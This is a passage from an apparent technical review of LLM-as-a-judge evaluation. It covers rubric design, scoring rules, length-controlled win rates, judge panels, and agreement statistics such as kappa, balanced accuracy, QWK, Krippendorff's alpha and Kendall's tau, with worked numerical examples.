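A newer study suggests the opposite about range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for judges using 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 for those using 1–7 or −3 to 3. The −3 to 3 scale was the main problem on toxicity, where judges using it rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges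 read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Longer prompts that defined the points reduced the error.

Together, the two studies give no reason to insist on a particular range. The meaning of the points matters more, and so does keeping the same scale throughout a comparison. Even after rescaling, one judge's scores for MT-Bench answers on Li and colleagues' three scales had an average ICC of only 0.74.

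### One overall grade or separate rubric items

A judge with a checklist can use it as background for a single grade or return a verdict on each item. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, uses separate yes/no verdicts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument for separate verdicts. If an overall verdict gives ten items equal weight, a difference on one item makes up only a tenth of the comparison, and the other nine can outweigh it. Readers also can't tell from the overall verdict alone which item decided it.

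A rubric should list each requirement separately if the judge is to grade each one separately. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a bad rubric, which awards ten points to a summary for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. A judge can't tell from that rubric how to grade a summary that is clear but wrong. Items can also overlap, so that the judge deducts marks twice for one mistake. *SoK* discusses this problem for law exams, where an early error may carry through the rest of the answer. The rubric should specify whether to grade the later steps against the correct law or against the student's own earlier decision.

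The judge can grade one rubric item per call or all of them in one call. *KWBench* (2026) shows its judge one item at a time, so that success on one item can't lead it to pass a failure on another. *Prosa* puts the whole list in one call to save money. The saving was moderate in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), where grading whole rubrics with three inexpensive models from September 2026 cost 18–45% less than grading item by item. Separate calls are the safer default, at least until a test on labeled responses shows that one call works as well.

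### Reference answers, guidelines and graded examples

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a judge's prompt matter by removing them one at a time (an ablation). Their judge, GPT-5.2, scored texts that nine LLMs had written for 200 instructions. The reference for each instruction was usually a passage by a professional writer. Thirty-six people with a background in writing scored the same texts. Feng and colleagues then paired the texts and counted how often the judge and the people scored the same one higher.

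| Judge's prompt | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered the average over the four tasks by 14.5 percentage points, and removing the reference lowered it by 25.5. For texts written from scratch, the judge without a reference did little better than chance. Each task had only 50 instructions, so the figures for individual tasks are imprecise, but the reference mattered most in all four.

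Yamauchi and colleagues found the opposite, that the scoring criteria mattered more than the reference answer. Their judges scored answers to BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.666 with the full prompt, 0.638 without the reference and 0.591 without the criteria. Removing both lowered the correlation to 0.487. The two studies probably differ because BIGGEN-Bench has criteria written for each question, which can contain much of what a reference answer would. Feng and colleagues wrote their evaluation prompts for whole tasks, so the reference had to supply the detail. If this explanation is right, a designer can leave out the reference when the rubric items are specific enough. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday computer tasks, withholds the reference answer from its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, but gives each item its own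 pass condition.

A reference answer can also mislead if several good answers exist. A legal argument may reach a different result from the reference answer and still deserve the same marks. *SoK* therefore favours items that don't presuppose one outcome, and a way to flag solutions the examiner did not foresee.

Detailed guidelines help up to a point. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests, describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. More detail can also change which errors a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers provided. Under the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct. Under the longest, 52.4% were, although overall accuracy barely changed. The judges' own near-unanimous verdicts supplied the labels for 553 of the 600 answers, so the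 study can't detect errors that nearly all of them made, but it shows that a longer prompt can make a judge stricter.

Adding graded examples to the judge's instructions takes little work and has a modest effect. In *Autorubric*'s test on students' chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on yes/no items from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller model trained on the same kind of answers had already reached 86.8%. The examples should include both passes and failures, or the judge may treat one verdict as the default. They must not come from the responses used to test the judge.

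### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a grade. This helps most when the prompt contains little else. In Yamauchi and colleagues' study, when the prompt included both criteria and a reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.666 when it reasoned first and 0.664 when it didn't. When the prompt included neither, the correlations were 0.487 and 0.422. Current models also reason internally, and users can often set how much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges were as accurate at a low setting as at a medium one, but these judges were given the correct answers and so may have had little to work out.

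A written reason is useful for finding out why a judge and a rater disagree, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that it may be a justification made up after the verdict. For requirements that a program can check, the judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) writes short Python programs and bases its verdicts on their output.

### Ties and missing verdicts

The prompt affects how often a pairwise judge declares a tie. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* allows a tie only if the responses are truly indistinguishable, while Tripathi and colleagues' prompt allows one whenever the responses are equally effective. Tie rates from different prompts are therefore not comparable.

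A judge may also return something unreadable or report that it can't decide. *ShellBench* allows up to two format corrections, and a task with an item the judge finds ambiguous doesn't pass. *Autorubric* lets the designer leave out an item the judge can't assess, give it partial credit or count it as zero. This choice can change the score considerably. If a judge passes 70 of 100 responses, fails 20 and returns nothing readable for 10, the pass rate is 70% if the designer counts missing verdicts as failures and 78% if the designer drops them. Dropping them is risky when one system's responses cause most of the missing verdicts, for instance because they are very long.

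### From verdicts to a score

Once the missing verdicts have a rule, the common scores are simple to define.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | Responses passed ÷ responses graded |
| Mean grade | Sum of the grades ÷ number of responses |
| Plain rubric share | Items met ÷ number of items |
| Weighted rubric score | Total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items |
| All requirements met | 1 if every item is met, otherwise 0 |
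| Win rate | (Wins + half the ties) ÷ number of comparisons |

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about how much of a medicine to take, and the rubric has five items.

| Rubric item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Warns about a dangerous interaction | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions a common side effect | 1 | Met | Met |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | Met | Not met |
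| Has a friendly tone | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Plain share** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.5** | **0.8** |
| **All requirements met** | | **0** | **0** |

The verdicts on each item are the same under every scoring rule, but A leads on the plain share of items met, B leads on the weighted score, and they tie under the strictest rule. B leads on the weighted score whenever the correct dose has more weight than the two items B misses combined. If the dose had a weight of 2, the weighted scores would tie. The weights are therefore a judgment about what matters, and the designer should fix them before seeing which system they favour.

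There are other ways to put the dose first besides weighting. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a response passes if its weighted score reaches a set threshold, so a threshold of 0.7 would pass B and fail A. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* separates hard rules from general principles and uses the principles only to rank responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules. Some rubrics also subtract points for serious faults. *Autorubric* gives these faults negative weights, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 2 for inventing a source, a response that met all five items but invented a source would score (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8.

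Requiring a response to pass every item makes sense when any failure would make it useless, but the judge's small errors add up. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the items a response has met, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 26% of perfect responses on a 15-item rubric. A response can also fail over a minor item. *ShellBench* uses this rule, and in 77 of its tasks at least one item checks whether the agent named the files it used, so an otherwise correct answer can fail for leaving out a file name.

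When tasks have rubrics of different lengths, the overall score can depend on whether the designer pools all the items or averages the tasks' shares. *Prosa* pools the items, which gives tasks with long rubrics more influence. If a system meets 5 of 10 items on one task and 2 of 2 on another, the pooled share is 7/12, or 58%, but the average of the two tasks' shares is 75%.

### Length-controlled win rates

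The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses give 60%. If the judge favours long answers, a system can raise its win rate by writing longer ones. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots in pairs, popularised a correction called the length-controlled win rate.

The correction is a regression. For each comparison, the analyst records the verdict and how much longer the system's answer was than its rival's, then fits a model that predicts the chance of a win from two things, a general advantage for the system and the difference in length. In its simplest form,

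log-odds of a win = a + b × (difference in length).

The analyst then sets the difference in length to zero and calculates the predicted win rate. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.3 per hundred extra words. If an answer is 200 words longer than its rival, its log-odds of winning are 0.8, or a 69% chance. If the two answers are the same length, the log-odds are 0.2, or a 55% chance. AlpacaEval's model is more elaborate and also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction.

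The corrected figure is a prediction about answers of equal length, which the system may rarely write. The correction also removes credit for length even when a longer answer covers more of the question. If the system's answers are nearly always longer by the same amount, the data can't separate the effect of length from the system's quality.

### Combining repeated runs and panels

A designer can run one judge several times or use a panel of different models. The results can be combined in the same ways as human labels, using a mean or median for grades and a majority or unanimous vote for yes/no verdicts. The designer can also pass a response if any judge passes it, which rejects the fewest good responses but accepts the most bad ones.

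When several judges use a rubric, the designer must also decide whether to combine their verdicts on each item or their final results. Suppose three judges grade a response on five items that must all be met, and each judge marks a different item as unmet. No judge passes the response, so it fails if the final results are combined. But it passes if the judges vote on each item, because every item gets at least two of three votes. *AsymmetryZero* votes item by item and counts a tied vote as a failure.

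The mean is a good default for combining repeated runs on a numeric scale. Yamauchi and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times, and the mean correlated with human scores at 0.666, compared with 0.647 for the most common score and 0.635 for a single run at the model's most predictable setting. When the judge's scores are split between 4 and 5, the mean can be 4.5, which preserves information about the split. Repeated runs don't always help. In *Autorubric*'s tests on chatbot conversations, they raised exact agreement with the labels by at most 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it by 2.0–4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano.

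As with human raters, the gain from a panel depends on how different its members' mistakes are. Averaging k equally noisy and independent verdicts divides the variance of the error by k. If the errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance falls only as much as it would with

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. However many judges with that correlation join the panel, it can never be worth more than about 2.6.

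The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors, as each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because the sample deliberately included sentences that divided people. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

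Averaging grades from several models can help when the models have opposite biases. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that some models tended to rate too high and others too low, and that averaging the ratings of three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. Averaging can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of rubric judges, all the LLM judges graded lower than people did on six of seven sets of graded responses, and the panel's median was never a statistically significant improvement over its most accurate member.

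A designer needs reference labels to identify the most accurate judge on a panel. In Kohli's study, the best judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, while the average judge scored 67.5%. A small panel is therefore reasonable protection against picking a weaker judge when the designer doesn't yet know which is best. Once there are enough labels to find out, the best judge alone may do as well for a fraction of the cost.

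## Measuring agreement with human raters

No single measure is enough to compare a judge's grades with those of human raters on the same responses. A judge may pass bad responses, score every response too high or rank essays in the wrong order, and each of the common measures misses at least one of these faults.

### Yes/no verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the judge's label matches the reference label. It is easy to explain, but a useless judge can score well on it. If people pass 90% of responses, a judge that passes every response agrees with them 90% of the time.

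Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For yes/no verdicts, the chance agreement is the product of the two raters' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa treats the judge and the human as equals. Sensitivity and specificity instead take the reference label as correct:

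- sensitivity = good responses the judge passes ÷ all good responses
- specificity = bad responses the judge fails ÷ all bad responses
- balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The table shows these measures for two sets of 100 responses. Passes and fails are equally common in the first set, while the judge and the human each pass 90% of the second.

| | Half pass | 90% pass |
|---|---|---|
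| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the human passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| **Raw agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 94% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 72% |

In the second set, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. *ContextAdapt* (2026) reports similar figures for two real judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave the same verdict on 90.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.453. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge they tested.

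### Is the drop in kappa a flaw?

Statisticians have argued about kappa since the 1980s. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* gives two objections to it. If two raters pass most cases because most cases really are good, kappa does not reflect that they were right. The calculation of chance agreement also assumes that raters always guess, which they don't.

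A veterinary example shows why kappa is useful. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who decided from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but rebalanced the agreed verdicts to be about half "yes" and half "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

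The low kappa was a useful warning that the examiners rarely agreed on which dogs to exclude, the rarer and more important verdict. Both examiners rejected one of the dogs, and they disagreed about seven others. Negative agreement, which is twice the number of shared "no" verdicts divided by the total number of "no" verdicts from both raters, was therefore 2/9, or 22%.

Some alternatives to kappa remove this warning. For yes/no verdicts, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2 × raw agreement − 1, which is just raw agreement on another scale. AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when all the agreement is on one verdict, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes. Suppose a human and an LLM judge both pass 90 responses, disagree on ten (five each way) and never both fail one. Raw agreement is 90% and kappa is −0.05. If the human's labels are right, kappa is the better guide,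 because the judge has missed all five bad responses.

But kappa can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the responses are good. If 90% of them are good, it still agrees with 90% of the labels, but its kappa is 0.59. In the table above, kappa fell further, to 0.44, because the second judge also missed half of the bad responses. Part of that drop comes from the mix of responses and part from a worse judge, and kappa alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

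Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for replacing kappa with balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix. Their reasoning starts from what a judge does to a comparison between two systems. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both, the expected difference between the measured pass rates is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × the true difference.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8. The multiplier, 0.8 here, is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). It increases with balanced accuracy, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the difference.

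Collot and colleagues give the example of two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptable responses cleared | 85% | 92% |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

They conclude that A is the better judge and that choosing by raw agreement would have wrongly favored B. Kappa, calculated from their counts, is also higher for B (0.42) than for A (0.38). But the case for A is weaker than it looks, because at this violation rate the two judges would detect a difference between systems about equally well. A preserves 61% of a true difference and B only 49%, but A's many false alarms make its measured rates noisier, which almost cancels that advantage. B would be the better choice if a person had to check every alarm.

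Their simulation supports balanced accuracy more generally. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the simulated systems best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement. However, the simulation didn't include kappa, and it drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which made many of them far worse than any judge a designer would consider.

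The choice of measure depends mostly on the reference labels. Balanced accuracy suits labels that are close to the truth, such as those from an answer key, especially if bad responses will be more or less common in use than in the test. Kappa suits labels from a person whose opinion is as fallible as the judge's. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because safety labels are often very unevenly distributed. Reporting the four counts in the two-by-two table is better, since readers can calculate all of these measures from them. Describing agreement as "moderate" or "substantial" adds little, because the cut-offs between these terms are arbitrary.

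### Ordered grades

On a scale of grades, a near miss should count for less than a large one. Ordinary kappa treats them alike. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the gap between the two grades:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

In quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the gap expected by chance is the average squared gap across all pairings of a judge grade with a human grade. Because gaps are squared, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Su and Liu, 2026) uses QWK as its main measure for this reason, and QWK is widely used in essay scoring.

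Mean absolute error (MAE) is simpler. It is the average size of the gap between the judge's grade and the human rater's. It is expressed in grade points, so a teacher can understand it, but it doesn't correct for chance. If nearly every essay deserves between 58 and 66, a judge that gives them all 62 has an MAE of at most about 4, even though it doesn't distinguish between any of the essays.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of grades follow a straight line:

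r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the human and judge grades for each response and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It ignores both the level and the spread of the judge's grades. Suppose people give five essays 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 12. One judge ranks them perfectly but halves every gap, and another adds two points to every grade.

| | Halves the gaps | Adds two points |
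|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Exact agreement | 20% | 0% |
| MAE | 1.2 | 2 |
| Average gap, with its sign | 0 | +2 |
| QWK | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the first judge, the squared gaps between its grades and the human grades are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. Pairing every judge grade with every human grade gives an average squared gap of 10, so QWK is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A judge that keeps the human average but halves each grade's distance from it always gets 0.8, apart from rounding to whole grades.

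A judge can have a correlation of 1 with human raters and still change a student's result. Suppose the average mark is 60, the pass mark is 40, and the judge halves each mark's distance from the average. An essay worth 36 will get 48, and the student will pass. This judge and the over-generous judge both have a QWK of 0.8, so QWK alone doesn't show which fault a judge has. The designer should also report the average signed gap between the judge's grades and the human grades, and compare the spread of the two sets.

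Exact agreement can make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade how much of a hidden scientific formula a model had recovered, on a five-level scale from unrelated or invalid to the complete structure. Five experts graded 135 of the same answers without seeing the judge's grades. The judge matched the experts' combined grade exactly on 66.7% of answers but was within one level on 98.5%, and the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.84.

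That QWK is partly a result of how the sample was chosen. Huang and colleagues chose similar numbers of answers from across the judge's range of grades, which is a sensible way to test every level but also makes the gap expected by chance large. If most of the answers the judge grades in practice fall on two neighbouring levels, the same small errors will give a lower QWK.

### More than two raters

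Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and doesn't need every rater to grade every response. It compares the disagreement within responses with the disagreement in the whole pool of ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement).

Suppose three raters mark four responses as pass or fail. All three pass the first response and fail the second. Two of the three pass the third, and one of the three passes the fourth. Each response gives three pairs of ratings, so there are 12 pairs, and four of them differ. The observed disagreement is 4/12, or 0.33. Across all four responses there are six passes and six fails. These 12 ratings can be paired in 66 ways, and 36 of those pairs differ. The expected disagreement is 36/66, or 0.55, and alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55 = 0.39.

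For grades, alpha weights each disagreement by its size, usually measured as a squared distance between the two grades. The calculation excludes any response with only one rating. Like kappa, alpha falls when most of the verdicts are the same.

### Rankings and ties

Someone who only wants to know which essays or systems are better can compare rankings. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties,

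ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau can differ sharply from the Pearson correlation. Suppose people give five essays 50, 55, 60, 65 and 100, and the judge gives the same essays 65, 60, 55, 50 and 100. The judge agrees on the best essay but reverses the order of the other four. The Pearson correlation is still 0.84, because the best essay's score is so far from the rest. The rank differences are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, and their squares sum to 20, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 20/120 = 0. Four of the ten pairs are in the right order and six are not, so tau is −0.2.

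Tau converts into a figure that is easier to understand. If there are no ties and a share s of the pairs is swapped, then τ = (1 − s) − s, so

share of swapped pairs = (1 − τ)/2.

A tau of 0.6 means that the judge and the human raters order 20% of pairs differently, and a tau of 0 means that they order half of them differently. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a drop in tau from 0.89 to 0.67 means four more disagreements.

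The conversion fails when there are ties. Suppose that out of ten pairs, the judge orders six correctly, swaps two and ties two. With all ten pairs in the denominator, tau is 0.4 and the share swapped is 20%, but the conversion gives 30% because it counts each tie as half a swap. If the analyst drops the ties, tau is 0.5 and the share swapped is 25%. Tau-b, a common version, adjusts the denominator for ties and gives 0.45 here. A tau that includes ties therefore can't be compared with an accuracy that leaves them out, even if both come from the same verdicts. Anyone reporting a ranking should name the version of tau and give the number of ties.

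### Single responses and whole systems

A judge can be poor at grading single answers and still rank systems well. Suppose system A gives a good answer 60% of the time and system B 50% of the time, and the judge gets a random 30% of its verdicts wrong. Its kappa on single answers is about 0.4. On average, it will pass 54% of A's answers (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40) and 50% of B's. If the judge grades 100 answers from each system, A comes out ahead about 71% of the time. With 1,000 answers from each, A comes out ahead about 96% of the time, because random errors in the two pass rates shrink as the number of answers grows.

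Averaging over more answers doesn't remove errors that favour one system, and it makes a wrong ranking look more certain. If the judge wrongly passes 40% of B's bad answers because of their style, but still passes only 30% of A's, then B's measured pass rate is 55% and B wrongly ranks first.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured both levels on the same data. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, each with one human vote, and had five models judge every comparison in both orders. They ranked the systems with a standard statistical model that estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses.

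| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Averaging verdicts worked well for the first two judges. On 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from either judge reliably reproduced that preference, while eight of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes. But GPT-6 Luna failed to reproduce the human preference reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. It strongly favoured Anthropic's systems. Before the study, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

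The kappas make the judges look worse than they are. Each reference label is one visitor's vote, which may be careless or a matter of taste. Han and Kim also excluded comparisons that humans had tied but let the judges declare ties, so the 12–22% of comparisons that a judge tied always counted as disagreements. In the rankings, a tie counted as half a win for each side, which lowered agreement with the human ranking much less. The human ranking reflects what visitors liked, so the results don't show that Haiku's verdicts are more correct than Opus's.

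In *ProactBench* (2026), pairs of judges also agreed more on how to rank models than on single labels. Kappa was 0.35–0.46 for the labels, and the Spearman correlation was 0.64–0.89 for the rankings.

Good item-level agreement is needed for marking a student's essay, blocking a harmful reply or telling a customer that an application is incomplete, because the error in a single result isn't averaged out. Choosing between two systems needs good system-level agreement, which the designer should measure on systems as close in quality as the ones being compared. Agreement on the ranking of a few very different systems is weak evidence. Six systems give only 15 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes Kendall's tau by 0.13.

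### Comparing the judge with human raters

A kappa of 0.6 may be excellent for grading essays but poor for checking final answers in mathematics, so a judge's agreement with people is usually compared with how well people agree with one another on the same responses. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges decided whether responses to 101 professional tasks met each rubric item. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The judges' average kappa with the two experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the first two judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

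That comparison is fair because every figure compares one rater with one other. Many studies instead measure how often the judge agrees with the majority or median of several people, and compare that with how often pairs of people agree. This favours the judge, because combining labels removes some of their errors. In the earlier example of independent raters who are each right 85% of the time, two of them agree on 74.5% of verdicts, but one of them agrees with the majority of three others on 81%. A judge of the same quality would also agree with that majority on 81% of verdicts, and so would seem six points better than the humans.

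*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by holding out each human in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. It re-examines three studies of judges for software tasks, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. By this standard, the best judge from each original study (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) agreed with people less than a held-out human did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

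He and colleagues also warn against testing a judge only on responses that people disagree about. Selecting those responses guarantees low agreement among their human raters, but the judge's ratings play no part in the selection, so the judge can appear better than the humans. When the researchers put a held-out human in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to outperform the other raters, just as GPT-4-turbo had. Reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed responses is still useful. On the descriptions of code changes, nearly half the items fell in the most disputed group, where alpha among the humans was only 0.24–0.40.

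The scientific-laws study has the same mismatch. The judge's QWK of 0.84 measures its agreement with the experts' combined grade, while the human-human QWK, which averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, measures agreement between pairs of experts. Agreement with a combined grade is usually higher, so the judge was probably a little worse than a sixth expert would have been. The judge had the same advantage on a separate set of yes/no checks, but its kappa with the combined label was 0.82, at the bottom of the range for pairs of experts (0.82–0.91).

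### The z-score test in *Judge's Verdict*

Comparing two averages doesn't show how large a difference matters. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for this and applies it to 54 models. Three experts scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a reference answer, and each model did the same task.

1. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' average, and reject the judge if it is below 0.80.
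2. Calculate kappa between the judge and each expert, and take the average.
3. Calculate kappa for each of the three pairs of experts, and find the mean and standard deviation of those three figures.
4. Calculate z = (judge's average kappa − experts' mean kappa) / experts' standard deviation.
5. Call the judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1.

The second stage identifies judges that pass the correlation test but agree poorly with human raters. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that gives systematically low scores, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first stage, and the second classed 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.

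The test's weak point is the standard deviation, which is calculated from only three kappas. If the experts' kappas are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the standard deviation is 0.016, and a judge at 0.77 fails with a z of −1.8. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.082, and the same judge passes with a z of −0.4. The test is therefore easier to pass when the experts' kappas vary more. The published figures are also hard to reconcile, because one model's kappa of 0.780 and z of −0.04 imply an expert mean of about 0.78, while the stated human average is 0.801.

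The term "super-consistent" can also mislead. Designers usually want a judge whose scores are close to the experts' consensus, and such a judge agrees with individual experts better than they agree with one another.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether an LLM judge represents a group of people as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 responses.

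1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each response, measure how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining raters. For categories, this is the share of them who gave the same label. For grades, it uses the squared gaps. Do the same for the rater who was set aside.
3. Count the share of responses on which the judge matches the others at least as well as that rater does, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
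4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human labels cost more. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
6. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for having run several tests.
7. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

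Suppose the judge and an expert are compared on 100 responses. The judge matches the other raters better on 15, the expert does on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 80% and the expert's is 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 65%, and the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059 = −2.5, a clear win before correcting for multiple tests. With an allowance of 0.1, the statistic is −0.8 and the judge doesn't win. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for its price, and because the result depends on the allowance, the allowance has to be fixed in advance.

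Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed with at least one prompt on nine of them. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, all the models tested passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge is unlikely to pass when the humans disagree a lot with each other, because the comparison becomes too noisy.

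The test requires the same people to label all the responses, which rarely happens with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of responses and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if the data rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement of 10% or more. If alpha among the humans is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so a 10% increase would lower alpha to 0.56.

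With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 47%, which is probably optimistic because the prompts were chosen and tested on the same data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

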